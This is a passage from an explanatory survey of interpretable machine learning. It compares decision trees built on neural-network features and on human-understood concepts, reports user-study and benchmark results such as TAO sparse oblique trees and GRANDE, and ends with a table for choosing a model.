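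Their user studies are also less favourable than they first appear. In one, people saw explanations for three images and had to pick the image the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 cases with the tree's decisions and in 87 with saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels. Guessing would give about 200, so the tree helped only a little and the saliency maps misled people. The tree's benefit was small partly because the survey hid the last decision on each path, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur.

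In another study, people classified very blurred images with help from a tree and a network that disagreed. They sided with the tree in 52% of cases and with the network in 28%, although each model was right for 30% of the images. Wan and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the tree. But that trust was not based on accuracy, and there is a risk that convincing explanations will create trust of this kind.

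Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a hard tree on top of a network instead. They trained a small network on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten classes. They kept its convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small regions of the image and produce 400 features. They then used TAO to fit a sparse oblique tree that imitates the remaining layers.

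TAO keeps the tree's layout fixed and refits the nodes from the bottom up. For each training example that reaches a split, it checks which branch would lead to a better prediction. Refitting the split is then a binary classification problem, with an L1 penalty on the weights that can also remove whole splits.

| Model on top of the 400 features | Test error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original layers | About 10.7% | 59,134 weights |
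| Sparse oblique tree | 11.7% | 11 splits, 1,298 non-zero weights |
| Axis-aligned tree (TAO) | 21.8% | 4,400 nodes |
| Axis-aligned tree (CART) | 23.4% | 5,567 nodes |

The sparse tree sends each input down one path to one of 12 leaves, and each leaf predicts one class. A tree with single-feature splits would have needed thousands of nodes and had twice the error. But each of the sparse tree's 11 splits combines between 32 and 219 features, and a reader doesn't know what any of them means.

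Each convolutional feature depends on a known region of the image, so Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán can map the regions that carry the most weight in a split. The split between bags and sneakers, for example, depends mostly on the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe leaves a gap. They found a bag that the network had mistaken for a shoe, drew in the missing corner, and both the network and the tree then classified it correctly. This supports their reading of that split, but it is only one example, and a location is less informative than a named feature such as "has laces".

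The tree and the convolutional layers also can't be trained together, because a hard tree passes no useful gradient back to those layers. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán accept this because they aim to explain features the network has already learned.

In both of these models, a tree is only as readable as its input features. A split such as "feature 217 > 0.8" has the same form as "balance > 10,354.5", but a reader cannot check it against the image or object to it.

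In several models from 2026, a network predicts concepts that people understand, and a tree then uses those concepts to make a decision. *ConceptTree* (2026) trains an ordinary axis-aligned tree on concept values to choose a robot's next action. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) spreads the concepts over the nodes of a tree with one path for each class, so that concepts on other paths have less influence on a prediction.

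*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes a tree that identifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts. When the concepts are not enough to identify the bird in an image, the tree passes the image to an unrestricted network that works directly from the pixels. For the other images, the tree's path fully explains how the concepts led to the species. It doesn't explain how the concepts were detected, but a person can check them against the photo. This approach needs a suitable list of concepts, and the images passed to the unrestricted network get no such explanation.

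### Choosing a model

A single tree is rarely the most accurate choice. Marton extended GradTree to GRANDE, a collection of trees that learns how much to weight each tree for each input. With default settings, GRANDE averaged 0.793 on the 19 harder datasets, compared with 0.762 for a random forest. After tuning, GRANDE scored highest on ten datasets, CatBoost on five, and XGBoost and a soft-tree method called NODE on two each. Seven of GRANDE's ten wins were on the eight smallest datasets, so established boosting programs remain a sensible first choice for larger ones.

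The alternatives in this section all learn new splits, so none of them can replace conversion when people must still recognise an existing tree after training. In that case, the safest option is to convert the tree and train only its leaf values and thresholds. A model that starts from random weights makes more sense when nobody needs the old tree.

| Situation | Suitable model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
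| An existing tree that must be respected | Converted tree with fixed features and paths, such as the threshold-only option in *Editable XAI* | Accuracy may improve little |
| A new hard tree with one feature per split | GradTree, compared with CART and an optimal tree | Struggles with many features or classes |
| A new hard tree where oblique splits are acceptable | DTSemNet, by Panda and colleagues | Each split can use every feature |
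| Images with a suitable list of concepts | Tree on concepts, as in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* | The network may detect concepts wrongly |
| Images without such a list | Sparse oblique tree on network features, by Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán | The features have no names |
| Accuracy alone, data in tables | Boosted trees or GRANDE | Too many trees to read |
| Accuracy alone, images | Ordinary network | No readable path |
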